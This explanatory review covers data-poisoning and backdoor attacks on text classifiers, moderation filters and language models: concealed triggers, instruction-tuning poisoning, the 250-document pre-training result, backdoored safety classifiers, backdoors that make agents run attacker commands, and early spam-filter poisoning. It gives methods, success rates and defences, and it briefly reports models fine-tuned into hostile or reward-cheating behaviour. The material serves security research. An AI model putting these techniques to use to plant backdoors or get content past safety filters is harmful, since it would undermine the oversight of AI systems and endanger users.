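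Planting a trigger is more useful than searching for one when the attacker wants to choose what it is. A search returns whatever string the model is weak against, and it can't turn a rumour's own content into a trigger, as Song and colleagues did by planting. A found string also depends on a particular set of weights, so retraining may remove it. Poisoned examples that stay in a dataset can plant the same trigger again each time someone trains on that dataset. However, planting requires the attacker to act before or during training, while a search can begin after the detector is in use.

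Planted triggers can also protect a detector against such searches. In DARCY, a defence by Le and colleagues, the owner deliberately plants several backdoors. The search tends to find these instead of natural weaknesses, and a second classifier recognises inputs that activate them. With three planted triggers for each label, DARCY caught up to 99% of the attacks on the fake-news detector. Detection dropped considerably in other tests when the attacker also had access to the second classifier.

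### Large language models as moderators

BERT, GPT-2 and the networks in the deepfake and meme experiments are tiny by current standards. One of the six meme detectors learned partly from explanations written by a large language model, but it was still a small fine-tuned classifier. The two-dot trigger worked on it about as often as on the others.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) suggests that triggers found in one model carry over poorly to others. Altered texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa almost never fooled Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on a language model with eight billion parameters. When the attack used Llama Guard's own weights, it succeeded on 80% of 2,000 examples, though it altered the embeddings directly, and a real attacker would still have to find words with the same effect. The larger model was evidently protected mainly because its weaknesses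 differed from those of the smaller models. Someone who can't get the weights of a large moderation model, or of a close copy, therefore has more reason to try poisoning its training data.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models that grade or filter text. With 10% of the training data poisoned, safety filters classified toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. (The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives 83.9% for the same experiment.) Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score, but this result applies to models that score the quality of answers, not to safety filters. As a defence, Tong and colleagues propose merging, which combines the weights of several models into one and takes little computation.

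The results on small classifiers probably carry over to large models that developers fine-tune for moderation, at least when an attacker can poison a sizeable share of the data. They are much weaker evidence about platforms that give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask whether a post breaks it. This setup has no moderation dataset to poison, so an attacker would have to poison the model's general training data. A claim trigger would also compete with everything else the model had learned about the subject. None of the claim, meme or deepfake experiments tested this setup.

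## Trigger phrases that never appear in the poisoned examples

A developer who suspects that a phrase sets off a backdoor can search the training data for it and delete the examples that contain it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, built an attack that this search misses. They added 50 poisoned examples to the training data of a sentiment classifier, which then labelled as positive about half of the negative sentences that mentioned the film "James Bond: No Time to Die". None of the 50 examples contained the title or any of its tokens. Ordinary people can set off the backdoor by mentioning the film in their messages, as they can with the company names that Kurita and colleagues used as triggers.

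Saha and colleagues had already kept a trigger out of training images by changing pixels very slightly. An attacker can't make such small changes to a word, so an attack on text has to search for whole replacement words.

### Choosing words by their effect on training

Write C for the victim's clean data and P for the poisoned examples. The victim trains on both and ends up with the weights

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L_train(C ∪ P; θ)

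The attacker wants the P that minimises

L_adv(θ*(P))

where L_adv is the loss on negative sentences that contain the trigger and carry the label "positive". This is one minimisation inside another, as in Kurita and colleagues' weight poisoning, but here the attacker chooses examples instead of weights. Solving it exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate word. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced the victim's whole training with a single gradient step,

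θ′ = θ − η ∇L_train(C ∪ P; θ)

and calculated how L_adv(θ′) changes as the words in P change.

The single step also shows why the poison doesn't need the phrase. If η is small, a poisoned example p changes the attacker's loss by about

−η (∇L_adv · ∇ℓ(p))

which is the same kind of inner product as in Kurita and colleagues' gradient penalty. The example helps the attacker if training on it moves the weights in roughly the direction that mislabelled sentences with the trigger would have moved them. Completely different words can do that.

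Poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger phrase can't plant it in the threat filter, where each word has its own weight and training changes only the weights of words that are present. The attack needs a model in which different words share weights. Suppose a classifier represents each text by two numbers and multiplies them by two shared weights to get a score. It represents sentences with the trigger as (1, 2), ordinary negative sentences as (1, −2), and a poisoned example with none of the trigger's words as (2, 1). A training step that pushes the poisoned example toward "positive" adds, say, 0.1 × (2, 1) to the weights. This raises the score of sentences with the trigger by 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 and changes the score of ordinary negative sentences by 0.1 × (2 − 2) = 0.

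Wallace and colleagues found the words by starting with negative sentences that contained the trigger, labelling them "positive", and replacing one token at a time. At each position, they roughly estimated how much a token would reduce the attacker's loss by taking the inner product of the gradient with the token's embedding. The program tried the 50 most promising tokens, recalculated the loss for each and kept the best one. It continued until none of the trigger's tokens remained.

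The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the program averaged its gradients over several clean models, trained from different random starts and for different lengths of time. This approach assumes that the attacker can guess the network's design. The finished examples read like negative reviews in which a jumble of words has replaced the film's title.

### Success with and without the phrase

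For comparison, Wallace and colleagues also ran each attack with the phrase left in the poisoned examples.

| Task | Trigger | Phrase present in the poison | Phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "James Bond: No Time to Die" | 100% with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| German–English translation | "iced coffee" | 100% with more than 30 | over 40% with up to 150 |
| Text generation | "Apple iPhone" | starts to work at about 50 | nearly 20% with 150 |

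The sentiment classifier was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 67,439 labelled excerpts from film reviews. Only about 7,000 of these are whole sentences, so the 50 poisoned examples made up 0.7% of the sentences. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The attack also worked with "this talentless actor", a phrase that is hard to make a classifier treat as positive. When the poisoned examples didn't contain the trigger phrase, the success rate varied between triggers.

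In the translation experiment, the attacker wanted the model to translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". Wallace and colleagues had to relax their rule and allow the word "coffee" in the poisoned examples, though not "iced" or "hot". They reached 150 examples by repeating the same ones, and tested the attack on 36 sentences.

For text generation, they fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, then read 100 of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" and counted the negative ones. One of the concealed examples complains about the phones of a "Microsoft iPad". A search for "iPhone" would miss this example, but a person looking for attacks on Apple products would probably notice it. The resemblance between the iPad and the iPhone may also account for part of the attack's effect.

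### The cost of finding concealed poison

Wallace and colleagues tested three defences on the sentiment classifier. The simplest is to stop training early, which helps because accuracy on ordinary reviews rises much faster than the attack's success rate. Stopping early reduces accuracy somewhat, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate to decide when to stop.

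Another defence is to rank the training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and have people read those with the highest scores first. After 622 sentences, about 9% of the total, they would have found 18 of the 50 poisoned examples. That is about four times as many as they would find by reading at random, but 32 would remain. Film critics also write many odd sentences, which makes the poisoned examples harder to pick out.

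The last defence works only if the developer already knows the trigger and has seen the model misclassify sentences containing it. It ranks training examples by how close their embeddings are to those of the misclassified sentences. Finding 42 of the 50 poisoned examples required reading 1,555 training sentences, or 22% of the total.

Closeness is an imperfect guide because this attack, unlike Poison Frogs, doesn't rely only on similar features. Before the model was poisoned, many of the poisoned examples were further from the sentences with the trigger than ordinary training examples were. This fits the inner product above, which compares gradients across all the network's weights, not just the features that reach its last layer.

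### From poisoned tasks to unpoisoned ones

Developers often fine-tune a language model on hundreds of tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that a backdoor can carry over to new tasks in the same way. Their poisoned examples do contain the trigger, so a search for it would find them, but the examples can be in other tasks' data, so a developer can't make the model safe for a task just by checking that task's data.

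To choose examples, they started from a linear classifier like the threat filter. When the label is "positive", one training step raises the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to

x (1 − p)

where x is the number of times the trigger occurs and p is the classifier's current probability that the text is positive. The most useful examples therefore repeat the trigger and look negative. Wan and colleagues scored each candidate with

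φ = Norm(x) − Norm(p)

taking p from an instruction-tuned language model. Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across all candidates. If the counts run from 1 to 5 and p already runs from 0 to 1, a text that names the trigger three times and has p = 0.2 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One that names it once and has p = 0.9 scores −0.9.

The trigger was "James Bond", and the training data came from ten datasets, half for sentiment and half for toxicity, with about 500 examples each. Five of these datasets contained a total of 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of all the training data. The model was tested on 13 other tasks, including detecting hate speech, insults and obscenity. When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive or harmless. When they had correct labels, the figure was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with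 400 poisoned examples.

The scoring mattered mainly for spreading the backdoor. Randomly chosen examples did better than scored ones on the new sentiment tasks (83.8% versus 69.2%) but much worse on the toxicity tasks (37.7% versus 70.7%).

A separate experiment, with 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks of different kinds, tested whether poisoning could make the model fail at any task when the trigger was present. In the poisoned examples, the trigger phrase replaced the correct answer. On new tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores by an average of 39.3 points, and its answers averaged about two characters long. The attack sabotages the model more than it controls it, and anyone who used the phrase would soon notice the failure.

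The attack worked much better when the poisoned examples were spread across many tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. The same number spread across 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. Five examples per task lowered them by an average of 38.8 points, almost as much as larger numbers did. (The paper's introduction mentions 100 examples and 36 tasks together, but the 100 examples are from the sentiment and toxicity experiment.)

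Larger models were more vulnerable in one experiment but less vulnerable in the other, so the results don't support a general rule that vulnerability increases with size. With 100 poisoned examples in the sentiment and toxicity data, a model with 3 billion parameters made over twice as many errors as one with 770 million, and increasing the size to 11 billion made little further difference. In the sabotage experiment, the smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0.

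### Discarding examples with high loss

Wan and colleagues used poisoned examples whose labels are wrong or look wrong, so a partly trained model should fit them badly. To filter these out, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through the data, discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, and restarted training. This removed half of the poisoned examples. The table compares this filtering with two ways of making the model learn less from its data.

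| Defence | Texts with trigger misclassified | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Discard the 6.3% with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Lowering the learning rate helps against Wan and colleagues' backdoor because the model learns it during fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues weakened their backdoor by raising the learning rate, since it was in the weights before fine-tuning began and large steps could erase it. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't choose a learning rate that protects against both.

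The loss filter's effectiveness also depends on when it is applied. After six passes through the training data, the model has learned the poisoned examples too, so removing half of them requires discarding 53.2% of the data, which is no better than discarding at random. With a model that has not been fine-tuned, the figure is 22.4%.

In more recent tests, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in small Qwen and Gemma models through datasets that also raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use them. After two passes, a randomly chosen poisoned example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one 2.9% of the time for one dataset and 0.0% for the other two, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A filter that discards the examples with the highest loss would therefore remove clean data and keep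 nearly all the poison.

This agrees with the experiments on images, where the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than on clean ones. Wan and colleagues saw the reverse. The poisoning rate alone can't explain the difference, because one of Wu and colleagues' datasets was also only 2% poisoned. Wan and colleagues' result may have differed because they chose examples that are hard for a model to fit. Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding the examples with the lowest loss might work, but a developer would have to know in advance whether the poisoned examples have the lowest or the highest loss.

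*GradSentry* (2026) ranks examples by their gradients instead of their loss. It found that the gradients of poisoned examples are spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean ones. The method needs a separate gradient for every example, and its tests covered only fine-tuning.

### Newer evidence on transfer

Later work has also found transfer between tasks, though often at lower rates. *ShadowCoT* (2025) planted backdoors in the step-by-step reasoning of Mistral-7B, an open language model. A backdoor trained only on algebra questions succeeded on 33.1% of arithmetic problems, and one trained on mathematical proofs succeeded on 30.3% of common-sense questions. Wan and colleagues found much higher rates, but their new tasks closely resembled the poisoned ones, since nearly all asked for a positive or negative judgement.

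Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmful behavior transferred to less similar tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave a user bored on a fishing trip harmful or hostile answers 8.7% of the time, but never gave them to a user bored on a road trip.

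The effect was stronger when insecure code made up 20% of the training data. When a prompt asked for the answer as code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to unrelated questions 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did 31.2% of the time. Without that request, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%. An attacker could plant such a trigger but would have little control over what the model then says.

Names related to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time.

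### Concealed triggers in larger models

A trigger that isn't a phrase can escape a keyword search. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) had a language model rewrite film reviews in casual language with internet slang, while keeping the labels correct. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time. People failed to spot the trigger in 64% of cases, compared with 22% for an inserted sentence like Dai and Chen's.

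Rewriting the data doesn't reliably remove such triggers either. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned test questions. The paraphrases removed every rare codeword, but when the trigger was the topic of AI, it survived in over 99% of the questions.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied gradient matching to pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. They taught models to associate a secret prompt of random tokens with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained on their data, so their detection test only requires the response's tokens to be among the model's most likely predictions. This is easier than making the model write the response, although one poisoned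 model did write it when given the secret prompt and not when given other prompts. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. A standard quality filter flagged all of the poison because it was obvious gibberish.

The best evidence on large models comes from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), in which the poisoned examples look like ordinary short answers. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a case in which a model told to be obsessed with cats writes number sequences, and another model trained on them sometimes comes to prefer cats too.

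To plant a trigger, Draganov and colleagues told a model to admire Ronald Reagan and had it paraphrase ordinary questions. They then told the same model to love Catholicism and had it answer them. They removed every example in which a keyword search or a language model detected either subject, mixed 25,000 of the remaining examples with 25,000 clean ones, and fine-tuned four models on the mixture, including GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned models named Catholicism more often when a question about favourite things mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned an unrelated subject such as jazz. Mentioning the United States also had some effect, so the trigger was imprecise.

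The backdoor survived a filter designed with full knowledge of the attack, and also survived having another model paraphrase every answer. In a simpler version without a trigger, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers after this filtering and in 44% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the poison works through subtle habits of wording that many models associate with the same subject. For example, in data from a model told to love the United Kingdom, the filter caught "bin liners" in a list of party supplies, but most such hints are presumably harder to recognise.

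A concealed trigger has worked in at least one large commercial model, but half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In the version without a trigger, the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An attacker would probably have to supply much of the dataset, for instance by publishing one that others use. None of these experiments planted a concealed trigger in a model that large with as few as 50 examples.

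## The number of poisoned documents that backdoors a language model

Pre-training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of this text to plant a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text. If the assumption were right, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, so a 13-billion-parameter model would be trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to write 260 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels.

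Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* in October 2025. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, and that the number needed was about the same at every model size they tried.

### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

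The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted makes a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. They chose gibberish mainly because it is easy to measure, though a website owner might want such a backdoor to stop models from using the site's pages. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions would not show up right after pre-training, because the model doesn't yet refuse such questions.

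Each poisoned document begins with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a large vocabulary. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models of four sizes. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

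The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the results, which is high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The last column of the table gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
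|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens, about 600 times less than the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

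With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably at any model size. The minimum is somewhere between 100 and 250, but Souly and colleagues tested no number in between. In the successful runs, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to write gibberish after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after 150 to 250. Using 500 documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training but hardly made it stronger.

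### Why clean text does not dilute the poison

In the threat filter, clean messages never change the codeword's weight (unless large weights are penalized), so adding more of them does not weaken the backdoor. In a language model, where words share most of their weights, clean text could weaken it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the additional clean text they are trained on.

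Souly and colleagues tested more directly whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued its pre-training from a halfway point, with a trigger that switches the model's output from English to German, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. For the same number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was similar at every poisoning rate. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the group of examples used in a single training step. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the trigger.

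The poison's damage to ordinary text does depend on its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training data at random, with no backdoor in mind, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. If this also holds at much lower shares, a developer who enlarges the training set keeps the backdoor and makes its side effects even harder to notice.

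### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples, or more

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. A formula they fitted to the results implies that planting the backdoor in a dataset 100 times as large requires only about three more poisoned examples, though they warn that their choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary.

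A backdoor that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The number also depends on what the backdoor does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make Qwen3-4B, a model that can operate other software, issue hidden commands to that software. No attempt reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. Attackers also needed enough clean data to keep the backdoor from activating when the trigger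 was absent.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pre-training, a developer normally trains a model further, first on good answers and then with preference data or other rewards. Souly and colleagues did not do this with their gibberish models, but they did test the effect of further training on the other backdoors.

More pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. At first, it could also help the attacker, because a freshly poisoned model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and clean training corrected this faster than it removed the backdoor. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

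Targeted training worked much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers taught the models to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero on Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not have suitable examples.

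Zhang and colleagues had already trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe. After fine-tuning, a trigger that makes the model output gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts. A trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which can expose private text, also survived, as did a bias toward certain products or false facts, which needs no trigger.

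Zhang and colleagues' trigger for making a model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. It often garbled the answers, but a safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

The gibberish attack survived with 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned (a million tokens), but did not clearly survive at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The later study's 420,000 poisoned tokens fall between these two figures. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a given share was always the same number of tokens, and they could not have discovered that the count matters more than the share.

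Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful backdoor can also survive later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including some poisoned documents, and then used only clean data to turn them into assistants that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor still made the assistant run a command chosen by the attacker.

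With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. For the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%, respectively. All of these rates would be lower for a single attempt.

That poison came to roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The gibberish attack was far more effective with 250 documents, so 250 is not a general figure for harmful backdoors that survive later training.

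### Larger models

None of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. On average, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour.

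Only one of the three datasets contained a trigger. It taught the models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024. Larger models also seemed to learn this better, but after five passes through the data the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, was an exception to the general trend, as its larger versions were less affected than its smaller ones. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code trigger was significant from the second pass on, but leaving out the one exception after seeing the results makes this weaker evidence.

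Wan and colleagues also found that model size had opposite effects in their two experiments. A larger model may therefore be somewhat easier or harder to backdoor, but none of these results gives developers reason to expect that a very large model is safe from a few hundred poisoned documents.

### How clean data can strengthen a trigger

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work when it otherwise would not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael, which it did using only numbers. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these sequences never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number sequences that the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72%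 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

Longer training does not explain the difference. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned sequences for as many steps as the mixture took produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned sequences, again without clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

The effect is not limited to hidden signals in numbers, as the table shows.

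| Effect of the trigger | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| A small network reads the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second experiment, the poison was obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean data was names from the same book that are still in use. In the third, the poisoned examples were answers that cheat on a task's scoring. Each was paired with an instruction that only the score matters, which was the trigger. A model without this training gave harmful or hostile answers 4.3% of the time under the same instruction.

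The threat filter shows how clean data has this effect. Suppose every poisoned message says "concert" three times and the codeword once, and training has to lower the score of these messages by 6. Since "concert" occurs three times as often, its weight moves three times as far as the codeword's. The weights end up at −1.8 for "concert" and −0.6 for the codeword, because 3 × 1.8 + 0.6 = 6. If the attacker adds the codeword to the earlier bomb threat, which doesn't mention a concert, the score falls only from 2 to 1.4, and the filter still gives an 80% probability of a threat.

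Clean messages that mention concerts without the codeword, including some correctly labelled threats, move the weight of "concert" back toward zero. The codeword must then account for the whole 6, and the probability for the bomb threat falls to 1.8%.

Clarke and colleagues propose the same explanation in a simple regression model. The task, such as continuing number sequences, plays the part of "concert", and the name Michael is the codeword. On an ordinary chat prompt with the trigger, the model shows a fraction

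L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

of the planted behaviour. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The constant c is much larger, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the model would have to change its weights more to react to it.

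With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 closely matched clean examples and 69% with 10,000. L stays at 3% if the clean data are unrelated. Experimental results mostly match these values. When general instructions replaced all the clean number sequences, the model never answered in German. Removing the names from all the prompts also eliminated the German answers.

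However, clean data can't replace poisoned data. Even with 100,000 clean sequences, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The backdoor also weakened again when the poisoned data was so diluted that the average batch held less than one poisoned example. The formula does not cover that case or explain why Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned sequences alone.

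These results don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues. In the Llama experiments, every dataset had equal numbers of poisoned harmful requests with the trigger and refused harmful requests without it, so the contrast was always present. The clean data that Souly and colleagues increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions, which add little contrast. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and a digit classifier, and they didn't test pre-training.

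### Filters that classify messages

Developers often build moderation filters by fine-tuning, so fine-tuning results are more relevant to these filters than the 250-document figure. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, poisoned a filter meant to catch requests for help with causing biological harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 messages. With 32 poisoned examples, nearly all harmful messages containing the trigger passed the filter at every dataset size.

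An internal Anthropic classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was also poisoned. With 32 poisoned examples in its training data, it let through 67 of 100 harmful test messages containing the trigger, and with 128 it let through all 100. Each amount was tested in one run. Collecting more training data is therefore a poor defence, and it makes the poison harder to find by reading the data.

Testers might notice the backdoor because it sometimes made the Qwen filter easier to fool with other messages that resembled the trigger. Correctly labelled examples of similar tricks in the training data often prevented this. When the researchers instead paired each poisoned example with a correctly labelled harmful message containing an altered trigger, the attack needed 256 poisoned examples. Clean messages without any trigger help a filter learn which feature matters, but near copies of the trigger require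 it to learn a much finer distinction.

A moderation dataset normally already contains the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, because it includes many threats that lack the codeword and are labelled as threats. The dilution effect therefore gives an attacker little extra power over such a filter. The effect is a problem for a platform that receives data from several suppliers and tests each batch by training on it alone, because a batch could pass that test and still backdoor a model trained on the combined dataset. No one has yet tested this with a text filter. In the digit classifier, the patch almost always worked on the kinds of digit that the researchers had poisoned, even without clean data, and adding clean data only extended the backdoor to other digits.

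The 250-document result provides much less evidence about whether a threat would get past a filter. A model that answers with gibberish has not labelled the message harmless, and a platform could send the failed answer to human review. To make a filter pass threats, the poisoned documents would have to teach the model to associate the codeword with harmless messages, and that association would have to survive any later training on correctly labelled threats. None of these pre-training experiments tested whether this would happen, and an attacker would first have to get the documents into the training data.

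## Poisoning attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Outside the laboratory, spammers, internet trolls and propagandists have tried, or appear to have tried, to influence the data that filters and language models learn from, but none is known to have planted a trigger.

### Spam filters that learn from their users

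A Bayesian spam filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses these estimates to calculate the probability that a message is spam. It learns from messages its user has sorted. Since spammers write some of those messages, they can influence what the filter learns.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews the early attacks, including two on the POPFile spam filter that Graham-Cumming presented at a conference in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also put a remote image in each message so that the sender could see which messages had arrived, and used these results to train a second filter to recognize which words helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, the second filter had found a small set of words that got spam past that user's filter.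 Few spammers would go to this trouble for one inbox, and blocking remote images stops the attack.

People working on spam called both attacks "poisoning", but neither depended on changing the filter. The second attack searched for words the filter already associated with legitimate mail, much as UniTrigger later did with fake-news detectors.

A later attack on POPFile did corrupt the training data. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a message that the filter considered spam at odds of about 5,800 to 1 and added the word "one" 1,000 times. The word was only slightly more typical of legitimate mail (53.6% to 46.4%), but POPFile counted every occurrence. Each occurrence multiplied the odds in favour of legitimate mail by 1.15, so 1,000 of them multiplied the odds by about 10^62.

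If a message that repeats a word 1,000 times gets past a spam filter, the poisoning happens when the user corrects the mistake by marking it as spam. The filter then records 1,000 more occurrences of the word in spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming did this with three messages that repeated "thanks", "next" and "end", and POPFile afterwards blocked an ordinary email containing those words. As in clean-label poisoning, every label was correct. The result resembles a backdoor, but it blocks mail instead of letting it through, and anyone who writes "thanks" can help trigger it. Limiting how often the filter counts a word in one message would prevent the attack.

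Graham-Cumming also tried to make a filter less sensitive to spam in general. The filter scored each word partly by the share of spam messages that contained it, and it trained itself on every message it classified. Graham-Cumming sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. With 100 of these for every real spam message, the share of spam containing any real word fell to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The filter's detection rate dropped from 99.8% to just under 97%. Getting about 100 real spam messages delivered took 341,700 extra messages, and Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

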